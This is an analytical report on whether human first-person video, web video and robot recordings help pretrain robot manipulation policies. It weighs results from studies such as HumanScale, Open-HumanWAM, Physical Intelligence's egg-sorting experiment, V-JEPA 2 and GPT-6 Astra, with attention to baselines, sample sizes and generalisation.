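Even if every tenfold increase in hours brings the same gain, each gain needs ten times as much extra video as the one before. Dyna's first 8-point rise in the mean took 9,000 extra hours, and its last 8-point rise took 900,000. Dyna's press release describes a path to 10 million hours. On the earlier estimate of several hundred thousand to a few million usable hours a year, that would be several years, and perhaps decades, of all the first-person handwork uploaded to YouTube.

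### Hours with labels, and hours with variety

First-person video helped robots much more when it came with a record of how the people moved. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* reports an average success rate of 52.5% when all 7,831 hours were used as plain video, just two more successes in 80 attempts than with no human video. Adding the paths of the arms raised the rate to 56.3%, and adding the finger movements as well raised it to 65%. *Open-HumanWAM* reports a similar effect in simulation. After the same amount of training on 1,000 hours, success with new backgrounds was 13.0% from video alone and 34.8% when half the footage had action labels. Longer training on video alone brought almost no improvement.

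Dyna's results seem to point the other way. When Dyna added up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video to a fixed 50,000 labelled hours, the error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120. The results probably differ because Dyna's model already had 50,000 hours of human movements to learn from, while the video-only models in the other two experiments had no labelled human footage. Dyna also measured prediction error here, not success. When it started from 250,000 labelled hours and added 750,000 unlabelled ones, the error fell only from 0.100 to 0.084.

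In the same experiment, error on human video was a poor guide to error on robot recordings. gmagazine reports that as the unlabelled hours increased, error on robot recordings fell by about two-thirds, while error on human video rose by 4%. A developer who tracked only the error on human video would have concluded that the extra footage was slightly harmful.

This supports the complaint in varunnair191587's *Scaling Blind* that no accepted measure can predict from a raw first-person dataset whether training on it will improve a robot. Zheng and colleagues' validation loss comes closest, though they tested it with only one training recipe and one pool of data. It may help a laboratory decide whether to add more of the same footage, but nobody has shown that it can rank datasets from different suppliers.

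In human video, as in robot data, variety tends to rise with hours. JD's researchers mapped the actions in their four subsets of EgoLive and found that the larger subsets covered more of the rare kinds of action. Of the five projects, only *Open-HumanWAM* varied hours and variety separately. It built two series of datasets from Lightwheel's EgoSuite-Open100K, each running from 100 to 5,000 hours. In one, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, starting from 62 tasks and 222 scenes at 100 hours. In the other, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes in the full 5,000 hours.

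With new backgrounds, the series in which variety grew gained 4.7 points more per tenfold increase in hours than the other series. The researchers conclude that developers should increase hours and variety together. But both series end with the same 5,000-hour dataset, so the first line is steeper mainly because the narrow sets started lower. On the fitted lines, 100 varied hours gave a score roughly 8 points higher than 100 narrow ones. This advantage for varied data agrees with the findings on robot data but not with Long and colleagues' test on human video.

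### New tasks and new places

Most of these experiments measured how much human video helps a robot learn a job from demonstrations of that same job. This is useful to a company that wants to automate a job, but the argument about abundance concerns a different kind of generalisation.

*Open-HumanWAM* provides the best evidence on new tasks. It compares two versions of a larger model, one trained on 14,600 hours of robot recordings and the other on the same recordings plus 45,900 hours of human video. Each version attempted 20 real tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations, using an instruction and a picture of the desired result. Average success was 20.0% without human video and 30.5% with it. In simulation, with a robot that was absent from pretraining, adding human video raised success from 11.5% to 13.9%. Human video seems to help with undemonstrated tasks, but the gains are smaller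 than most of those for practised tasks.

Zheng and colleagues tried a less demanding test, in which the robot saw one demonstration of a new job, along with 100 demonstrations by people. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Versions without the large-scale human pretraining failed, and so did versions without the short stage of matched human and robot recordings. That stage had included folding towels, so folding shirts was a fairly small change. The researchers did not repeat the test with different amounts of pretraining video, so the results don't show whether the ability grows with hours.

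None of the five groups has published a test that varies the hours of human video and then tries the robots in unfamiliar buildings. Dyna has tested two models at customers' sites they had not seen before, where DYNA-2 met the production standard in 87% of its work and the older DYNA-1 in 46%. Both had met it nearly every time in Dyna's own building, so in-house tests can miss large differences between models. But the two models differ in design, and Dyna has not reported results at those sites for versions of DYNA-2 trained on fewer hours.

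These studies have mostly tested changes of tablecloth, background or lighting. *Open-HumanWAM* reports a test on real robots with a different tablecloth and lighting, in which a policy pretrained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, against 1 of 40 for a policy without human pretraining. Such changes alter what the camera sees but barely affect how the arm has to move. JD's finished model, trained on all 53,000 hours, had its largest lead over π0.5 under these conditions. When testers moved the objects to new positions, so that the arm had to move differently, π0.5 was still slightly ahead.

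## Can human video replace robot data in pretraining?

Adding human video to a robot's training usually helps, but a developer with money for another 1,000 hours of recordings still has to choose between filming people and steering robots. The choice depends on whether human video can replace robot recordings or only makes them more useful. Until June 2026 there was little direct evidence on this, because most experiments held the robot data fixed and varied the human video.

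### Five thousand hours of each

In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues pretrained copies of one world-action model on either first-person video or robot recordings, in equal amounts of up to 5,000 hours. The video came from HumanNet, and software converted the hand movements into gripper positions and openings. The robot recordings came from several kinds of robot and included exact gripper movements. They then trained every copy on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations from AgiBot World, 100 for each of 15 tasks.

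The researchers then measured how well each copy predicted the robot's movements in held-out recordings. One set showed the 15 practised tasks with different objects, and the other showed 25 tasks that had not appeared in post-training.

| Pretraining | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
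| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

The first row is worked out from the paper's statement that 5,000 hours of human video cut the two errors by 35% and 24%.

Pretraining on human video and on robot recordings gave similar results on practised tasks. On new tasks, the error was about 20% lower with human video, and 100 hours of it did better than 5,000 hours of robot data. The error after robot pretraining stayed near 0.025 at every dataset size tested, and at 5,000 hours it was only about 5% lower than with no such pretraining.

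These are prediction errors, which can be badly misleading when used to compare different kinds of policy. Here every copy had the same design, and in Cowling's tests lower error went with higher success among policies of one kind. So the ranking is probably right, but we can't infer from a 20% lower error how many more cups would reach the coaster.

Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the greater variety of human video. In the two-hour samples they used to compare idle time, they also measured how widely the hands or grippers ranged over the workspace and how much their paths differed between demonstrations. They counted the distinct verb-object pairs in the task descriptions and the distinct scene words in the captions. Human video scored higher on all four measures.

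The two word counts should be compared with care because the human video has more trajectories per hour. The 100-hour human dataset contained about 45,000 separate trajectories and the robot dataset about 8,000. At those rates, a two-hour sample holds about 900 human trajectories or 160 robot ones. If each trajectory has its own description, the human sample would contain more distinct pairs even if the two sources were equally varied.

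### Where the 90-point gain came from

The abstract of *HumanScale* reports that human video lowered error by 24% and raised success on real robots by 52.5% and 90%. These gains are measured against no pretraining on robot data or human video, but the abstract's wording, "with the same amount of pretraining data", makes them read as gains over robot-data pretraining.

In real-world trials, Ma and colleagues compared two policies on a two-armed robot that had to place a cup on a coaster, sort fruit and vegetables, and use a stamp. Both policies started from Wan 2.2, a general video generator, and were trained last on the same robot demonstrations, but only one was trained on human video in between. That policy succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones, compared with 40.0% and 0% for the other. The trials did not include a policy pretrained on robot recordings.

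The 24% has the same baseline. Against robot pretraining, the figure is the 20% in the table.

The trials show that pretraining on human video can turn a policy that fails completely with new objects into one that nearly always succeeds, but pretraining on robot data might have done the same. The real trials used practised tasks with new objects. The most similar recordings are those of the 15 practised tasks, on which the two sources had nearly equal errors (0.0067 and 0.0071). Human video was clearly ahead on new tasks, which the researchers did not try on a real robot.

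### Faster hands and fewer rooms

Matching the sources by hours favours human video because people work faster than teleoperated robots. By the counts above, a human trajectory lasts 8 seconds on average, while a robot trajectory lasts 45 seconds, including some idle time. An hour of human video therefore holds more than five times as many trajectories as an hour of robot data.

Speed alone can't explain the result on new tasks. At the same rates, 1,000 hours of robot recordings contain about 80,000 trajectories, nearly twice as many as 100 hours of human video, yet the human video still gave the lower error. On practised tasks, speed could account for the whole difference. A logarithmic line through the results for 100 and 5,000 hours of human video puts the error at about 0.0072 after 1,000 hours, or about 450,000 trajectories. Roughly 400,000 robot trajectories gave an error of 0.0071.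 Counting trajectories is also imperfect, since a 45-second robot recording may contain several actions that an editor of human video would split into separate trajectories.

A developer with a fixed budget would judge the fairness of the comparison differently, because teleoperation costs more per hour and equal spending would buy more hours of human video. Matching by hours probably understates the advantage of human video per dollar, even though it overstates how effective the video is as training data.

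The choice of robot data matters more than the choice of unit. Ma and colleagues chose their human video for variety, but their robot recordings came from a limited range of laboratory set-ups. The backgrounds and objects in those recordings were less varied than even those in the 1,500 demonstrations used in post-training. They also filtered the robot data to remove every task that appeared in post-training or testing. They don't describe doing this for the human video, and people filmed in kitchens and workshops may well have done some of the 25 "new" tasks.

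The flat line for robot data shows only that more hours from the same few settings did not help with new tasks. By contrast, when Physical Intelligence added more homes to π0.5's training, performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose. A fairer comparison of the two sources would restrict the human video to as few rooms and tasks as the robot data, or use robot recordings from hundreds of homes.

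Even so, the result is surprising. For practised tasks, varied human video with estimated movements was about as good a preparation as the robot data that laboratories could readily pool in 2026, and for new tasks it was better, as measured by prediction error. The robot data had exact action labels and came from a robot's own body, but these advantages did not make up for its lack of variety. Ma and colleagues call their results "encouraging, but still preliminary".

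### A rematch in simulation

Five months later, many of the same researchers repeated the comparison in *Open-HumanWAM* and measured success instead of error. They pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, then gave each model the same demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks. This time the robot data came mostly from AgiBot World and ABC-130K.

| Pretraining | Success with new backgrounds | Success with everything altered |
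|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3% | 27.6% |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 45.6% | 22.4% |

In both altered conditions, robot data had a small lead at 100 hours, but human video was ahead from 500 hours upwards. By 5,000 hours, human video also led by 7.3 points at the familiar table. With 2,500 attempts per condition, the leads at 5,000 hours are too large to be luck in the trials, but luck could explain the smaller lead of 1,000 hours of human video over 5,000 hours of robot data with new backgrounds.

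Success with robot data did not level off here as it had in *HumanScale*. After 100 hours, models pretrained on human video succeeded about 25% of the time with new backgrounds. Those pretrained on robot data started slightly higher and rose to 45.6% with more data. More varied robot recordings may explain the difference from *HumanScale*, but the measure and the test tasks were also different.

The set-up also suited human video. The researchers used only the robots' head cameras, without wrist cameras to show the grip up close. They had found that adding wrist views after pretraining on human video could remove much of the benefit of that pretraining. In one version of the model, success with new backgrounds fell from 46.1% to 34.1%. In a later version it fell by only 2.5 points, so the problem seems fixable.

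### Teaching a robot to sort eggs

Physical Intelligence tested the opposite order, with robot data first and human video afterwards. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues) examines whether a policy already trained on many robot recordings could learn something new from a few hours of video of people.

One of their tasks was to sort eggs. The company's robots had recordings of packing eggs into cartons, but none of sorting them by colour. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded about five hours of sorting white eggs into one carton and brown eggs into another. The researchers used this footage in three steps:

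1. Software tracked the head camera and both hands, and converted the hand movements into those of an imaginary gripper, much as *Ego2Robot* does.
2. Annotators described each short stage in words, as they do for robot recordings.
3. The model trained on an even mix of this data and robot recordings of the most similar task, here packing eggs. It learned to predict both the next stage in words and the movement.

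The method treats a person as another kind of robot. It has no step to make human and robot images look alike. It also doesn't estimate when the hand opens or closes, because that is hard to see while the fingers are around an object. The policy learned when to open and close the gripper from the robot recordings alone.

In the test, a bowl held six white and six brown eggs. The policy trained only on robot data chose the right carton for 57% of the eggs it placed, little better than the 50% expected from chance. With the human video, accuracy rose to 78%, and the robot placed four more eggs correctly on average.

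Human video also helped with three other tasks. Success at tidying spices in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar bedroom from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing new kinds of object from a table rose from 53% to 63%. The abstract's phrase "nearly double" fits the two tidying tasks better than the other two. Each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts, so the 10-point gain at clearing tables could be due to chance.

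Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment from weaker starting points. They began with a model that had no robot training, then used models pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the company's combinations of scene and task for the robots under test, and finally the full π0.5 mixture, which added other kinds of robot. Human video brought no benefit at 0% and 25% but clear gains at 75% and 100%, and the full mixture raised those gains further. On the dresser task, human video may even have worsened the policies with less pretraining.

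Egg sorting shows most clearly that the robot data made the human data usable. More robot pretraining hardly improved the policy that had no human video, since none of the added recordings showed sorting. But it greatly improved what the policy could learn from the five hours of video of people sorting eggs.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' internal representations of human and robot recordings. These formed separate clusters after little pretraining but overlapped after broad pretraining, so what a model learned from human hands was more likely to affect how it controlled the gripper. This fits the results but doesn't prove that the overlap caused the transfer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume, because a model with fewer scenes and tasks in its pretraining data probably had fewer recordings too.

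### Why one group needed robot data first

*HumanScale* seems to contradict this finding, since its model learned from human video before it had seen any robot recordings, but the two experiments used video for different purposes. Ma and colleagues used up to 5,000 hours as general preparation, then used 1,500 robot demonstrations to teach the model to apply what it had learned. Kareer and colleagues used three to five hours per task to teach something specific that was missing from the robot data. A model can learn that from so little footage only if it already relates human hands to robot grippers.

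Policies can also make that connection without broad robot pretraining. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 28 hours of video of people cooking, along with robot demonstrations of six tasks such as stacking and pouring. They gave the model separate small networks for human and robot movements, so that it didn't have to move the gripper the way a hand moves. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, the average success rate was 12.0% from robot data alone and about 42% when the video was added. With the video but shared networks for human and robot movements, as in π0, the rate was 17.5%.

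So the threshold that Kareer and colleagues found is probably specific to their recipe, in which people and robots share everything. A different design can lower it. The simple recipe is attractive for a company that already has a large and varied robot dataset, but a laboratory without one would do better to copy Li and colleagues' approach.

### When people and robots do the same job

*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues) tested whether these gains would hold in other laboratories. Several universities recorded people doing the same tasks under a shared protocol, then trained and tested policies on three robots. Two each had a pair of arms with simple grippers, though the arms were mounted differently, and the third was a humanoid with many-fingered hands. Each policy made 20 attempts per task in familiar conditions and 20 with new objects and surroundings.

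Training on human and robot data together improved performance by up to 30%. The one exception was a robot with side-mounted arms, which got worse at opening a bag and loading groceries while the other two robots improved. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that this robot's build had forced its operators to load the bag differently from the people in the videos. If so, the human video showed a method that the robot couldn't use.

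They also varied the human video while keeping the robot data fixed. Some of it was *aligned*, meaning people did the robot's task in the robot's own setting. The rest showed the same task in many other places. Neither eight hours of the varied footage nor the aligned footage alone brought a significant gain. Combining two hours of each did, and performance rose further as the varied footage increased to eight hours. The aligned footage seems to help the model learn from the varied footage, much as EgoScale's short stage of matched recordings helped it learn from the rest of its human video.

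*EgoVerse* also varies the number of people while keeping the hours fixed, a test that *HubEgo-100K* described as missing from the field. With two hours of footage of people folding clothes in one room, models trained on more people predicted a new person's movements better. Training on more rooms likewise improved predictions in new rooms. However, these results only measure how well the models predict human movements, and the researchers did not check whether a robot would benefit.

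*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much robot data aligned human video can replace. A robot trained to fold cloth did much worse when its training data was cut from 300 robot demonstrations to 100. Adding 500 human demonstrations to the 100 brought success back to 80% in familiar conditions, 60% with new cloths and 80% in new places. With only 20 robot demonstrations, adding the same human data did not restore performance.

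However, after broader training on human video of many tasks and about 90 hours of robots moving objects and folding towels, the model needed only 20 demonstrations and the aligned video to reach 80%, 80% and 60%. The amount of robot data a new job needs therefore depends on what the model has already learned. The result doesn't show what human video could have done alone, because the earlier training also included robot recordings, and folding towels is similar to folding cloth, even though the objects and places were different.

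### Substitutes or complements?

Human video reduces the need for further robot demonstrations of a job the robot is already learning, and for broad robot pretraining when the available robot data are narrow. It makes robot data more useful when those data teach a model to control a robot at all.

Li and colleagues found that human video could substitute for robot data in pretraining. They recorded 50 robot demonstrations per task in each of 3, 5 or 10 places, and tested the policies in new places with new objects.

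| Places in the robot data | Robot data only | With 28 hours of human video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% | 29.7 points |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% | 21.1 points |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 12.5 points |

The gain from human video shrank as robot data grew. Robot data from five places plus human video gave the same average as robot data from ten places without it, so 28 hours of video of people cooking helped as much as 250 more robot demonstrations per task. The confidence intervals are wide, at 8 to 15 points either way, and this ratio of video to demonstrations would surely differ for other tasks.

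Kareer and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with gains that grew as robot pretraining became broader. The two findings are compatible because they involved different kinds of robot data. More demonstrations of the same job provide much of what human video would have added, such as practice with new backgrounds, while recordings of many other jobs help the robot interpret human video of this one. Sun and colleagues saw both patterns in a single task. Human video helped little when the robot had 20 demonstrations, but when it had 100, the video made up for the loss of 200 others.

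Kareer and colleagues also compared human video directly with recordings from the robot they were testing. Human video was nearly as good for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, but clearly worse for clearing a table, where it scored 25% against 65% for the robot's own recordings. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the 63% the paper reports for human video elsewhere. Recordings from a different robot arm also helped with the table, but less than the robot's own, so human video seems to be about as useful as data from another unfamiliar robot.

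At larger scale, whether robot data or human video helps more depends on how the robot will be used. In *Open-HumanWAM*, increasing robot pretraining data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised success from 2.8% to 11.5% on simulated tasks that the policy attempted without demonstrations, using a robot it had never controlled. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised success further, to 13.9%. Per hour, the robot data added about 13 times as much as the video, although it was added first, when gains are easier.

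After the policies had trained on demonstrations of each task, the order reversed. In altered scenes, success was 71.0% with 8,475 hours of robot pretraining and 70.8% with 14,618, so the extra 6,000 or so hours did not help. Adding the human video raised success to 74.4%. A company that plans to record demonstrations for each job may gain more from human video, while one that wants a robot to work without them still needs more robot hours.

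Many developers now pretrain on both at once. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) describes joint pretraining on 4,530 hours of robot and simulated data and 1,480 hours of human video, with a training objective that relies most on the human movements that software could estimate reliably. The proportions in each training batch may matter too. In the real trials of *Open-HumanWAM*, when the share of robot examples went from about 24% to 50%, success rose from 19% to 27% on hard tasks but fell from 42% to 31% on easy ones. The researchers take the gain on hard tasks as evidence that human video had been crowding out the robot data, but with 100 attempts in each group, either change could be luck.

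### What robots still have to learn from robots

Human video improves some parts of a movement more than others. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept robot training fixed and increased the human video from about 18 to 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in wrist position fell by about a fifth, but the errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose showed no consistent improvement.

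The researchers suggest two reasons. Tracking errors can hide a small turn of the wrist but not a long reach, and human and robot hands make different adjustments once they touch something. More hours of the same footage would not fix either problem. Success in simulation did rise, from 38.3% to 43.8% for a VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model, but with 240 attempts each, gains of that size could be due to chance.

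The mistakes that Physical Intelligence's robots made support the same conclusion, with one exception. Kareer and colleagues separated reasoning errors, such as putting a necklace in the wrong box, from dexterity failures, such as fumbling it. On the dresser task, human video cut reasoning errors from 62% to 23%, while dexterity failures rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because the robot more often reached the steps that require dexterity. In egg sorting, however, dexterity failures fell from 43% to 15%.

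Human video can also improve aim. Li and colleagues analysed trials in places where human video had clearly raised success. On five of their six tasks, the robot-only policies failed only by missing by a few centimetres, and the success rate was 83% with human video, against 29% without it. Human video seems to teach a robot where to put its gripper to within a few centimetres, which is accurate enough for a cup. The evidence is much weaker for finer work. In *Open-HumanWAM*'s trials without demonstrations, no version of the model plugged a cable into a power strip, whether it had trained on 45,938 hours of human video or none.

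## Does ordinary web video help, or only footage recorded for robots?

The largest gains from human video came in experiments that used first-person footage with tracked hands, much of it commissioned. Most web video is third-person. If robots can learn only from first-person footage, the supply is limited to what developers pay people to record and the small share of online video that shows a worker's own view. The supply is far larger if ordinary clips also help.

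A rough calculation suggests that third-person video could be much less useful per hour than first-person video and still matter. YouTube gains perhaps 1.4 million hours of usable first-person handwork a year, out of 263 million hours of video. The total is 188 times larger, or 2.27 tenfold increases. Dyna's robots gained about 11 points per tenfold increase in video. At that rate, the rest of YouTube would add another 25 points if an average hour were as useful for training as an hour of first-person handwork. If it were a tenth as useful, the gain would be 14 points, and at one part in 188 it would be nothing. The real figures would surely be lower, because Dyna measured jobs its robots had practised and much of YouTube is gaming and music.

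Footage recorded for robots differs from an ordinary clip in several ways, including the viewpoint, the hand tracking and the lack of cuts. *HumanScale* showed that video can prepare robots well even if it wasn't recorded for them, since its human video came from HumanNet, which was largely gathered from the web. But that video was first-person and came with estimated hand movements, so the result doesn't extend to ordinary third-person clips.

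### Starting from a video generator

Most world-action models already build on ordinary web video, because they start from video generators trained on it. 1X (2026), a maker of humanoid robots for the home, gives the usual argument that models pretrained on images and text learn to recognise and describe things more than to predict how they move. Developers then need tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data to teach such a model tasks that people find simple. A video generator has to predict motion to produce a believable clip, so it should need less robot data.

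In *HumanScale*'s real-robot trials, a policy built on the video generator Wan 2.2 and then trained directly on robot demonstrations, with no stage in between, failed every time with new objects. What Wan 2.2 had learned from general video was therefore not enough on its own. The trials didn't test a policy without a video generator, so they can't show how much worse a robot would do with no web video at all.

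NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports a cleaner comparison using Cosmos 3, the company's own family of video-generating models. Researchers trained two policies on DROID with the same recipe, data and computation. One started from the base model, and the other from a version that had also trained on action data from many domains. The first succeeded in 28.1% of attempts on RoboLab, a simulated test, and the second in 36.8%. Because the policies differed in the training behind their starting points, the gain of 8.7 percentage points is better read as a measure of what recorded actions add to a model already pretrained on video. NVIDIA instead calls the result clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture.

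Neither comparison varies the web video itself, so neither can show whether more of it would help.

### More computation on the same kind of video

Rhoda AI, whose whole method depends on web video, tested this question more directly in a September 2026 study, *Does Scaling Web-Video Pre-training Help Real Robots Do Real Work?* The study compared seven checkpoints (saved versions of a model) across four model sizes on a single industrial task with a 100-second limit.

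Checkpoints that predicted held-out web video more accurately also did better on the robot. If this holds in general, it would be very useful, because a developer could judge a pretraining run without testing it on a robot. But, as with Zheng and colleagues' five policies, both measures could rise together without one causing the other. Here, more computation should improve both. A larger model might also be a better controller for reasons unrelated to its training clips. To rule that out, Rhoda would need models of the same sizes trained on the robot data alone, or on video in which nobody handles anything.

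Rhoda also varied the number of robot demonstrations, and pretraining appeared to matter more when there were fewer of them. Policies pretrained with three different amounts of computation performed within 8 points of one another with all the demonstrations, but were 31 points apart with a quarter of them. The p-value is 0.07, which means that chance would produce a pattern this strong about one time in 14 if pretraining made no difference. Researchers usually require one in 20 or less, so the result is suggestive but could still be luck.

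It fits the finding by Li, Prakash and colleagues that human video helped less as robot data grew. Web video may likewise help most when a robot has few demonstrations of its own, and may add little for a factory that can afford to record the full set.

Rhoda changed the size of its models and the amount of computation used to train them, but not the amount of distinct video. A bigger model trained for longer can learn more from the same clips, so the study supports training more thoroughly on the same web video, but it doesn't show whether another million hours would help. DreamDojo's developers added footage without extra training, and the model's predictions hardly improved. Together, the two results make it plausible that computation, rather than the supply of clips, currently limits such models. However, the results come from different models, and only Rhoda measured a robot's performance.

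The study also covers one job, for which the robot had demonstrations. It doesn't test new tasks or new buildings.

### A million hours of web video and 62 hours of robots

An older experiment did test new places. In June 2025 Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a video model pretrained on more than a million hours of web video, mostly from YouTube. Meta's researchers hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict a compact description of the missing parts instead of their pixels, so it did not have to predict details such as the exact pattern of leaves moving behind a window.

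The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one on 62 hours of DROID recordings. The second network takes the description of the current scene and a proposed gripper movement, and predicts the description of the scene that would follow. To act, the robot needs a picture of the desired result, such as the cup on the coaster. Software tries out many possible movements in the model and picks the one with the smallest value of

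‖P(E(o), a) − E(g)‖.

Here o is the current camera image, g is the goal picture and a is the movement. E is the network trained on web video, and P is the network trained on robot recordings. The robot carries out the chosen movement, takes a new camera image and repeats the search.

Meta tested this on robot arms in laboratories that had contributed no training data. Peike Li, in an essay on sources of robot data, reports success rates of 65 to 80% at picking up and setting down objects the robot had never encountered, without any training on the task. Handling new objects in new places is much closer to the kind of generalisation in dispute than the practised jobs in most experiments with first-person video.

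The limits are considerable. Grasping a cup and putting it down is among the simplest tasks for a robot arm, and the researchers still had to supply intermediate pictures for the longer tasks, such as one of the object in the gripper. The robot took about 16 seconds to choose each movement. It was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several before finding one that worked.

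"Sixty-two hours is nothing," Li writes, but those hours came from DROID, which is unusually varied for its size. A 62-hour sample of it probably shows far more rooms than most robot data of that length. The scarce training data was therefore also varied, as it was in π0.5. The success rates of one model also can't show how much of the result came from the million hours, because that would take a second model trained with less web video and the same robot data.

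Li concludes that video can teach a robot what to expect of objects and how they move, which covers most of perception, but not how to act. This agrees with the evidence that human video improves a robot's aim to within a few centimetres but helps less with wrist rotation and fingertip movements. Li's distinction may be slightly too sharp, since Dyna's lockbox result suggests that fine control can improve too when the footage includes tracked hands.

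### Newer models built on general video

Runway, known for its video-generation tools, has since applied its video pretraining to robots. *Praxis-1 is now available* describes a world-action model that learns from large-scale video how objects behave and how tasks unfold. A developer then fine-tunes it for a particular robot. Runway published the research on 30 September 2026 and has released the model's weights for anyone to use, so outside laboratories can test it, which they can't do with Dyna's or Rhoda's models.

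Praxis-1 reportedly succeeded in 46.2% of attempts on RoboLab-120, the 120-task version of NVIDIA's simulated test, and in six of ten attempts at a real job handling planks. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on the plank job could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%, by the usual margin of error.

The RoboLab score means more. RoboLab tests visual, relational and procedural skills, such as recognising an object, understanding where it should go and doing things in the right order. On a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard from NVIDIA, the older π0 succeeded in at most 6.4% of attempts in any of three task groups, and GR00T N1.6 in at most 10.0%. NVIDIA also found that policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, which uses real robots. So Praxis-1, which is built on general video, is competitive with models built on robot data and captioned images. It still needed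 robot data for fine-tuning, and we can't tell how much each kind of data contributed to its score.

The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* makes a bolder case for internet video. The model takes a picture and an instruction and generates a video of the task, which the robot then uses as a plan. In one demonstration, an arm put a bottle on a sheet of paper on a cluttered desk, although the scene and the task were new to the model. The model consistently outperformed leading VLAs on such out-of-distribution tasks. But it generates video, whereas a VLA outputs movements directly, so either this difference or the difference in training data could explain the result.

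ZEGO's low yield suggests that online video is a limited source of usable first-person handwork, although the institute describes online video as a "near-limitless source of human demonstration data". That description is fairer for a planner like this one, which can learn from a clip even when software could not track the hands in it.

### First person against third person

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the camera's viewpoint. To do that, researchers would have to pretrain one copy of a model on first-person video and another on the same number of hours of third-person video, give both the same robot training, and compare how often they succeed in unfamiliar rooms.

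In *pretrain_robot_only*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of pretraining mixtures for the OpenWAM project, each totalling 600 hours. The human video came from EgoDex, a first-person dataset, and the robot recordings came from RoboCOIN. One version used only robot recordings. Adding a version with 600 hours of third-person clips would not be hard, and it would supply much of the missing evidence, at least on a small scale.

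To compare first-person video fairly with ordinary web clips, researchers would have to remove its movement labels. EgoDex includes measured hand positions, which a typical YouTube clip lacks. If researchers compared tracked first-person video with untracked third-person video, they would credit the viewpoint with whatever the tracking had contributed. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, most of the benefit of first-person video came from the record of movement attached to it. This suggests that first-person video helps much less without its labels.

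First-person and third-person video may each be better for some skills. A head-mounted camera shows the fingers and the object from close up, and its picture resembles what a robot's head camera records. But it swings when the wearer's head turns and often misses the rest of the room. A fixed camera across the kitchen shows where the cup came from, who else is reaching for it and how the whole body moves, but the fingers may occupy only a few dozen pixels. First-person video should therefore help more with grasping, and third-person video might be as good or better for predicting the order of steps in a long task. Tests would need to score the two skills separately, since an average could hide the difference.

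Comparing equal hours would also be a demanding test for web video, whose main appeal is its quantity. A second comparison, at equal cost, would be closer to the decision a developer faces. It could, for example, compare 600 hours of commissioned video with as many hours of filtered web clips as the same money buys.

### GPT-6 Astra

The model that surprised roboticists most in 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is neither a VLA nor a world-action model. OpenAI released it on 3 September as a general model for computer work, coding and science. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that earlier language models mostly gave instructions that a separate robot model had to carry out. Astra sets the gripper's positions itself. It briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models. An OpenAI employee had it paint a picture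 of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the picture improved over several attempts.

On RoboLab, Astra scored well above the policies that start from video. Its score of 74.8%, shown below, comes from a test NVIDIA published in October, as reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). That score depended on a set-up built around Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Astra scored 66.3% when it output the movements directly (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*).

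| Model | Success on RoboLab |
|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 policy, from the base model | 28.1% |
| Cosmos 3 policy, from the version also trained on action data | 36.8% |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% |
| Best specialised model in NVIDIA's October test | 51.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct movements | 66.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with Codex | 74.8% |

These results all come from simulators, which can be paused while a model computes its next move. Results on real robots are more mixed. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. Each decision took 18.56 seconds, and putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. At that speed, Astra could make five decisions in the 100 seconds Rhoda allowed for its industrial task, and about two in the 37-second cycle of a BMW loading station, which 数智前线 uses for comparison.

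Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, used a two-armed robot to test where Astra's ability comes from. When Astra worked from the camera images and controlled the movements, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. So Astra's success on these tasks doesn't come only from planning in language. Each attempt cost about $5.

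量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes XDOF's tests on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of its attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points either way. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, a task at which various models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts.

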